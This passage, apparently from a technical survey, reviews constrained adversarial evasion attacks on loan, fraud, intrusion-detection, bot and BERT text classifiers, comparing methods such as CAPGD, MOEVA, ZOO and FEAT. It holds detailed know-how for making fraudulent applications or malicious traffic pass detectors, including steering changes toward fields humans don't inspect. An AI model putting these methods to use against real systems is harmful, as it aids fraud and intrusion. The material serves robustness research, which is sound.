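A gradient, or a difference between two scores, shows which changes raise the loss but not which are valid, so an attack has to enforce the rules separately. It can correct the input after every step, so the next step starts from a valid point, or it can run without rules and deal with invalid results at the end.

### Masks for fixed features

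A mask has a 1 for every column the attack may change and a 0 for every fixed column. Multiplying each step by the mask keeps the fixed columns at their original values. The attack also has to apply the mask to random starting points, momentum and later corrections, because all of these can change a fixed column.

If an attack scales each step to a set length, masking the fixed features after scaling can shorten the step. Suppose the slope is 3 for a free feature and 4 for a fixed one, and each step has length 1. Scaling first gives a step of (0.6, 0.8), which the mask cuts to (0.6, 0), while masking first moves the free feature by the full 1. The Lending Club data has 19 fixed features, so an attack that masks last can lose much of every step.

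Some features are neither free nor fixed, because they depend on others. The instalment on the loan form in the first section has to change whenever the term does, so masking it would make every change of term invalid. A mask is the right tool for a fixed feature, such as the total that a customer has borrowed in the past, which Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) mention in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. A new application can't change that total.

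### Rounding to the nearest allowed value

Rounding gives every column a value of the right type. Cartella and colleagues use the following rules:

- A yes-or-no value above 0.5 becomes 1, and any other becomes 0.
- A whole number moves to the nearest integer.
- A negative value becomes 0 if the feature can't be negative.
- In a one-hot group, the largest column becomes 1 and the others become 0.

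The result has valid types, but the model may classify it correctly again. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens with images, whose pixels have 256 possible levels. They ran published attack tools with default settings, converted the resulting images to whole pixel levels, and tested them again.

| Attack | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
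|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM (repeated FGSM steps) | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | ImageNet | 58% | 6% |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 100% | 28% |
| NES gradient estimates with PGD | ImageNet | 100% | 53% |

The tools attacked different models, and Duan and colleagues warn that comparing them may be unfair. The drop in successes within each row is more reliable. It doesn't depend on whether an attack has access to gradients, since Carlini–Wagner and ZOO both lost about 90% of their successes.

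The effect of rounding depends on how the attack chooses the size of its changes. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the class boundary. In the ImageNet comparison by Chen and colleagues, the average Carlini–Wagner change had an L2 length of 0.37. Spread evenly over 268,203 values, that would be 0.18 of a pixel level per value, which rounding would erase. ZOO's average length of 1.20 corresponds to 0.59 of a level per value. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. The default budget of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, and when Duan and colleagues changed it to exactly 76 levels, the remaining gap disappeared.

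BIM lost nothing to rounding because its steps are whole pixel levels. But the version in Foolbox, a widely used attack library, adds a binary search that makes the final change as small as possible. With that search on, the loss from rounding rose from zero to 90%. HopSkipJump runs a similar binary search in every round.

An attacker can try to repair the damage from rounding or leave a margin for it. On MNIST, rounding reduced Carlini–Wagner's success from 100% to 88% when any wrong class counted as success, and the pixel-by-pixel repair that Carlini and Wagner had proposed restored it to 100%. That repair uses gradients repeatedly, so Duan and colleagues consider it hard to add to a zeroth-order attack. The attacker can instead leave a safety margin, for example by raising the constant κ in the attack's objective so that the attack continues past the decision boundary. This increased Carlini–Wagner's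 success after rounding but required larger changes or more computation, and it did not help ZOO.

### Steps that stay on the grid

An attack can avoid rounding at the end if all its steps are multiples of the spacing between allowed values. ZOQO, a method by Bar and Giryes (2025), in *ZOQO*, does this for zeroth-order optimisation. Its main purpose is to train models whose parameters take few bits, but Bar and Giryes also tested it on attacks. For b bits and values between R_min and R_max, the spacing is

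s = (R_max − R_min)/(2ᵇ − 1).

In each round, ZOQO draws a random change u whose entries are all multiples of s and queries the model at x + u and x − u. It then moves each column by a fixed amount in the direction that column changed in the better of the two queries. This amount is the intended step size rounded down to a multiple of s, but never less than s.

Bar and Giryes combined this scheme with SignHunter and with random guesses at the gradient's signs, and compared the scheme with rounding a finished attack. The table gives the share of attacks that had not succeeded after 10,000 queries.

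| Target and attack | Bits | Rounded at the end | Kept on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model, SignHunter | 8 | 8% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model, SignHunter | 4 | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened model, SignHunter | 8 | 53% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened model, SignHunter | 4 | 33% | 57% |
| MNIST, ordinary model, random signs | 8 | 33% | 35% |
| MNIST, ordinary model, random signs | 4 | 30% | 74% |

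With 256 levels, staying on the grid lowered attack success by at most three percentage points in these tests. With 16 levels, it lowered success by 24 points against the hardened model and by 44 points for random signs. Rounding at the end worked comparatively well because SignHunter, like FGSM, moves every pixel by the full budget.

The 4-bit results are hard to interpret, because Bar and Giryes reduced the models' precision as well. The CIFAR-10 budget was also only 12 pixel levels. If the 16 allowed values span the whole range, they are 17 levels apart, so a single step would exceed the budget.

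A yes-or-no feature is a one-bit grid. If its value is 0 and u is 1, ZOQO clips x − u to 0, so its two queries compare the original value with a complete swap. This one-sided difference ranked the swaps correctly in the two-feature example. But ZOQO treats columns separately, so it can leave a one-hot group with two active columns or none. It also moves every column in every round, which could exceed a limit on the number of changed features.

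### Rules that link features

Masks and rounding handle one feature at a time. For a rule that links several features, such as "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt", an attack can use projection, a penalty or repair.

Projection moves an invalid input to the nearest valid one. Suppose an attack lowers the total debt on the loan form from $124,000 to $110,000 but leaves the mortgage at $120,000 and the card debt at $4,000. The two debts now add up to $14,000 more than the total. The nearest point where they equal the total spreads this error equally over the three numbers, giving a mortgage of $115,333, card debt of −$667 and a total of $114,667. But card debt can't be negative, and setting it to zero would make the sum wrong again. The nearest point that satisfies both rules has a mortgage and a total of $115,000 each, with no card debt.

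An attack that projects onto one rule at a time can therefore break an earlier rule while enforcing a later one. Rules that form a convex set have a single nearest point, but whole numbers and the repayment formula don't form convex sets, so finding the nearest valid input can be a difficult search. The distance budget also conflicts with rounding, because rounding after projection can exceed the budget and projecting after rounding can produce 7.4 credit accounts again.

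A penalty lowers the attack's objective when the input breaks a rule. The attack then maximises

ℓ(f(x′), y) − Σ penalty(x′, rule),

where each penalty is zero if x′ satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the debt rule, it could be the absolute difference between the total and the sum. For a rule that one number must not exceed another, it could be the excess, or zero if there is none. The attack can cross invalid inputs on its way to a valid one, which helps when no single small step is both valid and useful.

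A penalty does not guarantee a valid input, however. If misstating the total by one unit adds a penalty of 1 but raises the model's loss by only 0.5, keeping to the rule gives the attack a better score, whereas if it raises the loss by 2, breaking the rule further does. A heavier penalty fixes this but can dominate the gradient, so that the attack mostly corrects violations and makes little progress towards a wrong class. Fixed-length steps can also jump back and forth across an exact equality without ever satisfying it.

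Repair recalculates the dependent feature from the others. In the debt example, it would set the total back to $124,000 and discard the attack's change. If the attack changed the loan's term, repair would recalculate the instalment using the repayment formula. This enforces the equation exactly, but the new value may fall outside the feature's allowed range or push the input over the distance budget. Repair also needs a formula that determines one feature from the others, and some rules don't provide one. For example, requiring a web address to be at least as long as its hostname doesn't determine either length.

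Repair can also make a gradient misleading. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 for each extra month of the term and by 0.003 for each extra dollar of the instalment. Based on the term's slope alone, going from 36 to 60 months should raise the loss by 0.24. But the repair also lowers the instalment by $109.70, which reduces the loss by about 0.33, so the net effect is a fall of about 0.09.

A gradient-based attack can avoid this error by computing the instalment by a formula inside the function it differentiates. By the chain rule, the slope for the term then includes the term's indirect effect through the instalment. A zeroth-order attack can repair each candidate before it queries the model, so the measured score includes the indirect effect. The rule can then be any program that computes a value, including a lookup table with no useful derivative.

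### CAPGD: a gradient-based attack with penalties and repair

Simonetto and colleagues proposed CAPGD in 2024 to improve on CPGD, their 2021 gradient-based attack, which runs PGD on the penalised objective above. They suspected that CPGD failed because its step sizes followed a fixed schedule, it ignored whether the objective was improving, it didn't check the rules between steps, and it always started from the original input.

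CAPGD starts one run at the original input and another at a random point within the distance budget ε. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among invalid inputs near the original. Each run then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective, take a step of size η and project the result back to within distance ε. Call this point z.
2. Move from the current point by 0.75 times the distance to z plus 0.25 times the previous movement, and project again. The second part is momentum, which keeps the attack moving in a direction that has worked.
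3. Repair every feature for which the rules contain a formula.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η, which starts at 2ε.

CAPGD starts with large steps to explore the region and uses smaller ones later to refine the result. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It also halves the step size if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. With ten iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 3 and 5, then after every later iteration.

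The run returns the point with the highest penalised objective. This can be an input with a high loss and a small violation, even when the run has found a valid input that the model also misclassifies. A final check counts an input as a success only if it is valid, misclassified and within the budget.

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with CPGD and LowProFool on five neural-network designs for tabular data. LowProFool is a gradient-based attack from 2019 that concentrates its changes on less important features and doesn't handle rules between features. The table gives robust accuracy on the Lending Club data and includes a version of CAPGD that doesn't repair the input at each iteration.

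| Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | CAPGD without repair at each iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 38.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 30.4% |

Against RLN, CAPGD found valid evasions for 99.7% of the correctly classified applications, while CPGD found none. On data about phishing websites and intensive-care patients, CPGD never lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, while CAPGD lowered it to as little as 10.9% and 10.2%, respectively. Across all experiments, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 inputs where CPGD and LowProFool both failed. It also succeeded on all 132 inputs where CPGD worked and all 3 where LowProFool worked.

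CPGD's settings probably explain part of the gap. Its step size at iteration k, out of K, is

η = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋).

The comparison used ten iterations, for which ⌊K/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold at every iteration. If each gradient has length 1, the steps add up to at most a ninth of the allowed distance. CAPGD's first step is 18 times as long as all of CPGD's steps combined. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about penalties in general than about CPGD with this schedule.

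Removing only the adaptive step size raised TabNet's accuracy on the patient data from 10.2% to 42.3%. On the loan data, removing only the start at the original input raised TabNet's accuracy from 6.3% to 33.1%, and removing only the random start raised it to 10.8%. Repairing at each iteration helped the attack only on the loan data, perhaps because those data contain formulas such as the one for the instalment, while the rules for web addresses are inequalities and if-then conditions, which the repair step can't enforce.

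On the fourth dataset, which contains botnet traffic with 756 features and 360 linear rules, none of the three gradient-based attacks, including CAPGD, fooled any of the five models. Giving CAPGD more iterations didn't change this. However, a search attack found valid evasions that reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero, so a constrained gradient attack can fail even on a model that is not robust.

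The experiments also provide less evidence about categorical features than about numerical ones. If the L2 distance includes the one-hot columns on their usual scale, the budget of 0.5 is too small to swap one category for another, as is the 0.2 used in the 2021 experiments.

### Corrections inside zeroth-order attacks on a loan model

Cartella and colleagues modified ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to correct data types and reset fixed features whenever the attack changed a candidate. They tested the modified attacks on the German Credit data against an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The goal was to make the model accept 82 risky applications that it had correctly rejected.

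With standard software, all three attacks failed every time, for a reason unrelated to discrete inputs. The software treated any application with a risk score below 0.5 as accepted, but the model's threshold was 0.192. ZOO's objective had the same fault. For a risk score p, it minimises

max(log p − log(1 − p), 0),

which is already zero at any p below 0.5. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with max(p − 0.192, 0). In one of their examples, an application had a score of 0.275, so the old objective was 0 and the attack had nothing to do. The new objective was 0.083, and ZOO changed the checking-account category, which lowered the score to 0.127 and got the application accepted.

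The table shows the effect of each correction. "Inspected fields" are the ten features that Cartella and colleagues assumed a human would check.

| Result | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with threshold 0.192 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrealistic values at that stage | 1.6% | 47.6% | 87.0% |
| Success after correcting types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
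| Inspected fields changed per application | 1.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Success with fixed features and a custom distance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inspected fields changed per application | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

ZOO's 1.6% is a share of values, not of applications. If it covers all 61 input columns, ZOO produced about one unrealistic value per application on average, so almost every application could have been invalid. The same calculation gives 29 for the Boundary Attack and 53 for HopSkipJump. ZOO probably produced fewer because it changes selected columns, whereas the label-only attacks start from a different input and move along lines that alter many columns at once.

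In the last test, Cartella and colleagues fixed the same four features as in the query counts of the previous section. All 82 attacks still succeeded with each method. They also changed the distance that the attacks minimise. A change to an inspected feature has weight α + βv, and a change to any other feature has weight β(1 − v), where α and β are constants and v is the feature's importance to the model. The lowest weights therefore go to features that matter to the model but that nobody inspects. Before they fixed any features, this distance alone cut by 64% the number of inspected fields that the Boundary Attack changed.

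The 100% success rates are not very impressive, because an attack counted as successful whenever the model accepted the application, however different it was from the original. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an input that the model already misclassifies, so they only have to keep it misclassified. The number of changed fields is more informative. HopSkipJump changed more inspected fields than any other attack in the final test, which is consistent with its difficulty in making small moves between categories.

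ZOO's success on trees is more surprising, because tiny finite-difference steps usually give a slope of zero on a tree. Its steps must have been large enough to cross some of the trees' thresholds, but Cartella and colleagues don't give their size. Their tables also contain no query counts, so the experiment doesn't show how much work it takes to find these applications.

They tested the approach on a real fraud-detection system, whose details they keep confidential. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%).

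### Filtering and correcting at the end

The simplest way to enforce rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. This works badly for attacks that change many columns. If each changed column has an 80% chance of being valid, independently of the others, 64% of the inputs are valid after two changes, 11% after ten and 0.001% after fifty.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, applied such a filter to seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and ZOO, on a neural network for intrusion detection. The filter rounded yes-or-no features, required exactly one network protocol, and checked that the service and connection flags were possible with that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the attacked inputs were invalid. Carlini–Wagner produced the lowest share of invalid inputs. FGSM, PGD and BIM were poorly suited to the task because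 they changed every feature.

The filter also reduced the damage when Grini and colleagues transferred the inputs to other models. PGD's severity score fell from 54.38 to 0.16 on a convolutional network, but Carlini–Wagner's fell only from 39.20 to 31.39 on a random forest. One score rose, from 35.39 to 44.13, for JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential features, against a nearest-neighbour model. Removing inputs can't create new successes, so either the rounding changed some predictions or the score after filtering is a share of the remaining inputs only, in which case the scores before and after filtering have different denominators.

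The 80.3% also depends on the exact filter. The published procedure keeps only TCP traffic and converts values to integers by casting. In many programming languages, casting 0.97 to an integer gives 0, whereas rounding gives 1. If the code truncated values this way, it would have rejected inputs that rounding could have saved. But it didn't check any numerical relationships, such as the one between duration and packet counts, so some of the inputs it kept may be impossible.

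Filtering out invalid inputs after an unconstrained attack leaves only those that happen to be valid, so the measured success rate can be far below what a constrained attack achieves. On the Lending Club data, plain PGD produced no valid evasions in the 2021 experiment, while CAPGD found them for most loan applications on four of the five models in 2024. The models and budgets differed, but a success rate of zero after filtering doesn't show that a model is robust.

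Correcting the results after the attack keeps more of them, but the attack cannot adjust to the correction. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi moved values back into the ranges of the training data and checked relationships and flags. ZOO succeeded on 4.8% of network flows against a random forest and on none against a logistic regression. But it had only ten iterations with four features each, so it could change at most 40 of the 78 features. With the same L∞ limit and the same rules, FGSM on a substitute model succeeded 23.8% of the time against the logistic regression. This suggests that ZOO failed because it had too few queries, not because the rules excluded every evasion.

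### Do rules hurt gradient-based attacks more?

Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) report in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that network rules greatly weaken white-box attacks but hardly affect ZOO. They ran each attack, then projected its results to satisfy four kinds of rule. The rules fixed the protocol, service and connection state, limited values to their types and ranges, preserved relationships between features, and kept each feature's mean and spread close to the original data. The last rule applies to a whole set of flows, so a tester can't check it on a single flow.

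On UNSW-NB15, a collection of ordinary and malicious network traffic, the rules reduced Carlini–Wagner's success rate from 99.30% to 42.20% and DeepFool's from almost 100% to 0.001% or less. ZOO reached at most 20.4% without the rules, and a run with them still reached 19.5%. On IoT-23, which contains traffic from connected household devices, DeepFool's success rate fell from 95.15% to 34.36%.

DeepFool's collapse fits the pattern that Duan and colleagues found with images. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so almost any later correction can return the input to the correct class. The experiment therefore shows how much success is lost when a minimal change is corrected after the attack. An attack with gradients could reduce that loss by correcting each step.

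The main comparison also involved different models, since Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacked a neural network while ZOO attacked a decision tree. On IoT-23, raising ZOO's difference step from 0.2 to 0.8 increased its success from 0.045, which may be a percentage or a proportion, to 27.84%. Alhussien and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration. A more specific reason may be that a tree usually splits a yes-or-no column at 0.5, so a step of 0.2 from either value never reaches the split, while a step of 0.8 crosses it. The step size may have limited ZOO much more than the rules did.

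The validity rates have a similar problem because they count every valid output, whether or not it fools the model. Without the rules, 75.34% of ZOO's outputs were valid, a higher share than for either white-box attack. Alhussien and colleagues suggest that ZOO stays closer to valid traffic because it relies on a substitute model, but ZOO needs no substitute. An input that an attack leaves unchanged also counts as valid, so if about 80% of ZOO's attempts failed, all of the valid 75.34% could have been failures. With the rules, the shares were 100% for ZOO, 80.88% for DeepFool and 75.85% for Carlini–Wagner. The rates below 100% indicate that the projection didn't enforce all the rules.

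Alhussien and colleagues also ran ZOO against the neural network that the white-box attacks had targeted, which removes the difference between the models. The rules reduced ZOO's success more on this network than on the decision tree, but much less than they reduced the success of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The type of model therefore explains only part of the original difference between ZOO and the white-box attacks.

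They measured the effect of the rules as the percentage-point drop in success rate, which favours weak attacks. An attack that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points. Carlini–Wagner lost 57 and still succeeded more than twice as often as ZOO did on the tree. ZOO's small loss is therefore weak evidence that zeroth-order attacks are less affected by the rules.

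## Searching the allowed values directly, and combining search with gradients

A search attack starts from the original input, replaces one allowed value with another, and uses the model's outputs to decide what to try next. Because it tries only allowed values, it never produces fractional categories that need rounding. In contrast, when Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump without constraints, it put numbers as large as 247,739 into the one-hot columns of a single category. A search attack also needs no derivatives, so it works on a random forest in the same way as on a neural network. Its main drawback is the number of queries it needs.

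### Greedy swaps

In each round, a greedy search queries the model for every allowed single swap and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Excluding changes to the loan amount, the German Credit application with four fixed features has 110 single swaps, so three rounds take at most 330 queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of rounds, free features and values per feature.

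Forward stepwise greedy search is more thorough because it also reconsiders earlier changes. It tries each new feature in combination with every subset of the features it has already changed, so it can drop an early swap that has become unnecessary. After t changes there are 2ᵗ such subsets. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, give the number of queries in round t, for N features with M values each, as

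(N − t) · M · 2ᵗ, starting from t = 0.

For network intrusion reports with 20 entries and 1,103 possible values per entry, the first round takes 22,060 queries, the second 41,914 and the third 79,416.

### Best-first search for the cheapest evasion

A greedy search follows a single candidate and may miss a cheaper route. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, treat the attack as a search through a graph. Each point is a valid input, each link is a change that the attacker can make, and each link has a cost. Their general algorithm, BF*, keeps a list of candidates ordered by a score, and one iteration works as follows:

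1. Take the candidate with the lowest score off the list.
2. Stop if the model misclassifies it.
3. Otherwise, score every input that is one change away and add the new ones to the list.

Uniform-cost search scores each input by the cost of the changes made so far. It always finds the lowest-cost evasion, but only after checking almost every input with a lower cost. The 110 single swaps in the German Credit application combine into about 3,600 inputs with two changed features and 63,000 with three, so finding an evasion that needs three swaps can take about 67,000 queries.

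Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this growth with a detector that has two features, each of which can move up to 30 steps in either direction. This allows only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different inputs. The paper's figures of 2⁶⁰ inputs and a 36-year search come from counting paths through the graph, but many paths lead to the same input, and BF* detects these repeats. The number of inputs becomes unmanageable only with more features.

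A* search ranks candidates by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first evasion A* takes off its list of candidates is the lowest-cost one. Such an estimate is easy to calculate for a linear model. Suppose the score has to fall by 3 and no column has a weight larger than 1. A category swap changes two columns, so it lowers the score by at most 2, and the attacker needs at least two swaps. A* can therefore postpone candidates that are far from the boundary. This estimate requires the model's weights, so A* is a white-box attack here even though it moves only between valid inputs.

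Kulynych and colleagues attacked 41 Twitter accounts that a logistic regression had classified as bots. Each change either moved a numerical feature to the next of 20 ranges or switched one posting app on or off. Evasion took 2.2 changes on average. A* examined up to 32 times fewer candidates than uniform-cost search. Multiplying A*'s estimate of the remaining change by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster. In theory, the evasion it found could then require five times the minimum total change, but in this test it always required only the minimum.

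Hill climbing, which resembles a greedy search because it keeps only the best candidate, also found the cheapest evasion every time. The full search was therefore useful mainly for proving that nothing cheaper existed, which matters to a defender who wants to know what an attack would cost. When Kulynych and colleagues allowed only changes that an attacker could buy, such as a ghost-written tweet for $2 or a like for 2.5 cents, 70% of the accounts could still evade detection, at an average minimum cost of $35.70.

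For a non-linear model, the gradient at the current input can replace the weights in A*'s estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate may be too high, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum-cost evasion. On a support vector machine, it still found the minimum-cost evasions and examined far fewer candidates than uniform-cost search. However, computing the gradients used up the time saved unless the attacker multiplied the estimate by more than 2.

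An attacker with only score access can use the model's confidence as the search score. Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognises websites from encrypted traffic, allowing the attack only to add dummy packets. Hill climbing succeeded on all 577 traces, in an average of 0.8 seconds, and added an average of 12 packets to traces of about 1,750 packets. A trace of that length has about 3,500 neighbours, one for each position and direction of a dummy packet, so even a few steps can require thousands of queries.

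### MOEVA: a population of candidates

Swapping one value at a time can break the rules that link features. For example, changing a loan's term without changing its instalment makes the application invalid. MOEVA, a genetic search called MoEvA2 in its 2021 paper, lets candidates break these rules temporarily on the way to a valid result, but it never changes fixed features or moves a feature outside its range.

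Simonetto and colleagues give it three quantities to minimise:

- the model's probability for the class that the attacker wants to escape;
- the distance from the original input;
- the sum of the penalties for broken rules.

MOEVA starts with copies of the original input, which is valid. Simonetto and colleagues found this more effective than starting from random inputs. In each generation, MOEVA creates children by combining the feature values of two parents, then randomly changes some of the free features. It queries the model once per child and calculates the distance and penalties without further queries.

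To decide which candidates survive, MOEVA compares them on all three quantities. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as low on each and lower on at least one. Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.3, a distance of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1, while B has 0.45, 0.2 and 0. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive, and a later child may combine A's low probability with B's validity. A would dominate a candidate with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Comparing candidates this way avoids having to set relative weights, which CAPGD needs because its objective adds the loss and the penalties together.

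The number of queries MOEVA makes per input is the number of generations times the number of children per generation. With the usual 100 of each, it makes 10,000 queries, regardless of the number of features. Inputs with more features may still need more queries, because a larger space may take more generations to search.

On the Lending Club neural network from 2021, MOEVA found valid evasions for 97.48% of the applications, while CPGD, CAPGD's predecessor, found them for 9.85%. MOEVA reached an 84% success rate within 12 generations. Random forests were harder to attack, and MOEVA's success rate was only 5.41% on one trained to detect botnets.

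Search attacks also succeed less often when the rules are more complicated. Simonetto and colleagues added columns that record whether exactly one of two features is above its training average, and required the attacker to keep them consistent. After retraining, CPGD's success rate on the loan network fell to zero and MOEVA's fell to 80.43%. On the botnet network, MOEVA's fell from 100% to zero. But MOEVA has no repair step, so an attacker who recalculated the new columns before each query might regain much of that success.

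### DiscreteZOO and the case for simple heuristics

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, adapted gradient estimation to words. Their attack, DiscreteZOO, can't add Gaussian noise to a word, so it samples neighbouring words from a public set of embeddings. If e is the current word's embedding and eₖ is a neighbour's, it estimates

ĝ = average over k of [f(eₖ) − f(e)] / ‖eₖ − e‖ · uₖ,

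where f is the attacker's objective and uₖ is a vector of length 1 pointing from e to eₖ. DiscreteZOO moves the embedding in the direction that improves the objective and then replaces the word with the one nearest to the new point. Every query therefore uses real words.

DiscreteZOO decides which words to attack first by replacing each in turn with a marker for an unknown word, which takes one query per word. It then makes one query for each sampled neighbour and one for the final replacement. If a sampled neighbour already changes the predicted class, DiscreteZOO keeps it and stops without using the estimated direction.

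Berger and colleagues attacked a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews. They allowed only replacement words with the same part of speech and nearly the same meaning as the original. The table compares DiscreteZOO with several searches and with baselines that pick replacements at random or take the most distant candidate.

| Method | Success and queries with rules | Success and queries without rules | Words changed without rules |
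|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 100%, 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Genetic search | 19.4%, 2,659 | 99.6%, 2,579 | 10.3% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4%, 33 | 97.9%, 119 | 17.8% |
| Random, one pass | 11.5%, 5 | 68.3%, 12 | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated passes | 17.3%, 15 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
| Most distant candidate | 12.3%, 5 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |

With the rules in place, DiscreteZOO did no better than the greedy search, except on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one follows from the other. There it had the highest success rate by about a percentage point. Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics suffice on these benchmarks. The rules left an average of 0.72 allowed replacements per word, or 2.63 counting only words that had any. DiscreteZOO sampled up to ten neighbours, so it usually tested every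 allowed replacement, and estimating a direction couldn't help it find a better one.

The conclusion is weaker for the tests without rules. Repeated random replacement needed only 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words, about four times as many as the greedy search. Random replacement is enough if any misclassification counts, but not if the attacker must keep the text close to the original. Under the rules, the genetic search used about 75 times as many queries as the greedy search and did no better. Combining partial solutions is more useful for loan data, where rules connect the features, than for a short list of synonyms.

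### A gradient for the shortlist, queries for the choice

An attacker with white-box access can use HotFlip's gradient ranking to narrow down the candidates, then query the model to choose among them. Many attacks on language models do this.

Bao and colleagues describe two such attacks on classifiers with categorical inputs. The first combines the forward stepwise greedy search with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects features by gradient size. In each round, it ranks all the features, keeps the top L and tests only those together with the subsets of earlier changes. This replaces (N − t) · M in the query formula with L, but the factor 2ᵗ remains.

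FEAT, their own attack, removes the doubling by treating the features as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machine pays best. It ranks the features by gradient and tries each of the top L once. It then repeatedly changes the feature with the highest value of

mean reward + √(α · variance · log t / n) + log t / n,

where t is the number of trials so far, n is the number of trials of that feature, and α controls how much FEAT explores. The reward measures how far the change raises the probability of a wrong class. Suppose that after five trials, feature A has a mean reward of 1.2 from four trials and B has 1.15 from one, both with zero variance. The scores are 1.60 for A and 2.76 for B, so FEAT tries B again because it knows less about it. After a few such trials, FEAT recomputes the gradient and makes a new shortlist. Its number of queries grows in proportion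 to the number of rounds.

Bao and colleagues tested these attacks on four datasets: restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, intrusion reports, Windows programs described by 5,000 yes-or-no signatures, and health records with 4,130 diagnosis codes. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of queries and the running time per input. The random shortlist is a version of FEAT that selects features without gradients.

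| Data | Forward stepwise greedy | Greedy with gradient shortlist | FEAT, random shortlist | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 97%, 24,000, 0.52 s | 96%, 7,000, 1.25 s | 90%, 2,057, 0.14 s | 97%, 887, 0.14 s |
| Intrusion reports | 80%, 37,000, 136 s | 77%, 127, 1.99 s | 74%, 2,500, 19.5 s | 92%, 111, 0.28 s |
| Windows programs | 88%, 213,256, 435 s | 80%, 27,758, 360 s | 87%, 9,959, 3.65 s | 91%, 5,923, 2.89 s |
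| Health records | 84%, 58,000, 482 s | 94%, 35, 27.5 s | 94%, 7,108, 167 s | 94%, 20, 0.35 s |

FEAT used the fewest queries of any attack in the table and matched or beat the success rate of every other attack. Compared with the random shortlist, the gradient shortlist raised success by up to 18 percentage points. On the health records it didn't raise success, but it cut queries from 7,108 to 20. The benefit was smallest for the Windows programs, whose features have only two values. Part of the improvement may come from FEAT renewing its shortlist each round, since the random version appears from Bao and colleagues' cost formulas to draw its shortlist only once.

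The query counts leave out the gradient computations. On the reviews, the gradient shortlist cut the greedy search's queries by 70%, but the attack took more than twice as long. The count of 111 for the intrusion reports also doesn't match FEAT's stated complexity, which includes testing every value of each shortlisted feature. A single entry has 1,103 values, so either the attack skipped most of them or the count leaves out some evaluations. Each attack also had a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, which may have lowered the success rate of the slow greedy searches.

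None of these tests includes rules that link features. Bao and colleagues note that a greedy search can handle such rules by rejecting swaps that break them. This is straightforward if a single swap can satisfy the rules, but a loan's term and instalment would have to change together, which takes more than one swap.

### CAA: gradients first, search on the remainder

CAA, the constrained adaptive attack that Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2024, runs the two kinds of attack in sequence. It first runs CAPGD, the gradient-based attack with penalties and repair, on every input, then runs MOEVA only on the inputs for which CAPGD found no valid evasion. The gradients don't guide MOEVA's search, but running CAPGD first reduces the number of inputs that need a search.

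The 2024 study covers five neural-network designs and four datasets: phishing addresses (URL), Lending Club loans (LCLD), botnet traffic (CTU) and the survival of intensive-care patients (WiDS). The L2 perturbation budget was 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage.

| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | BF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 93.2 |
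| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 93.8 |
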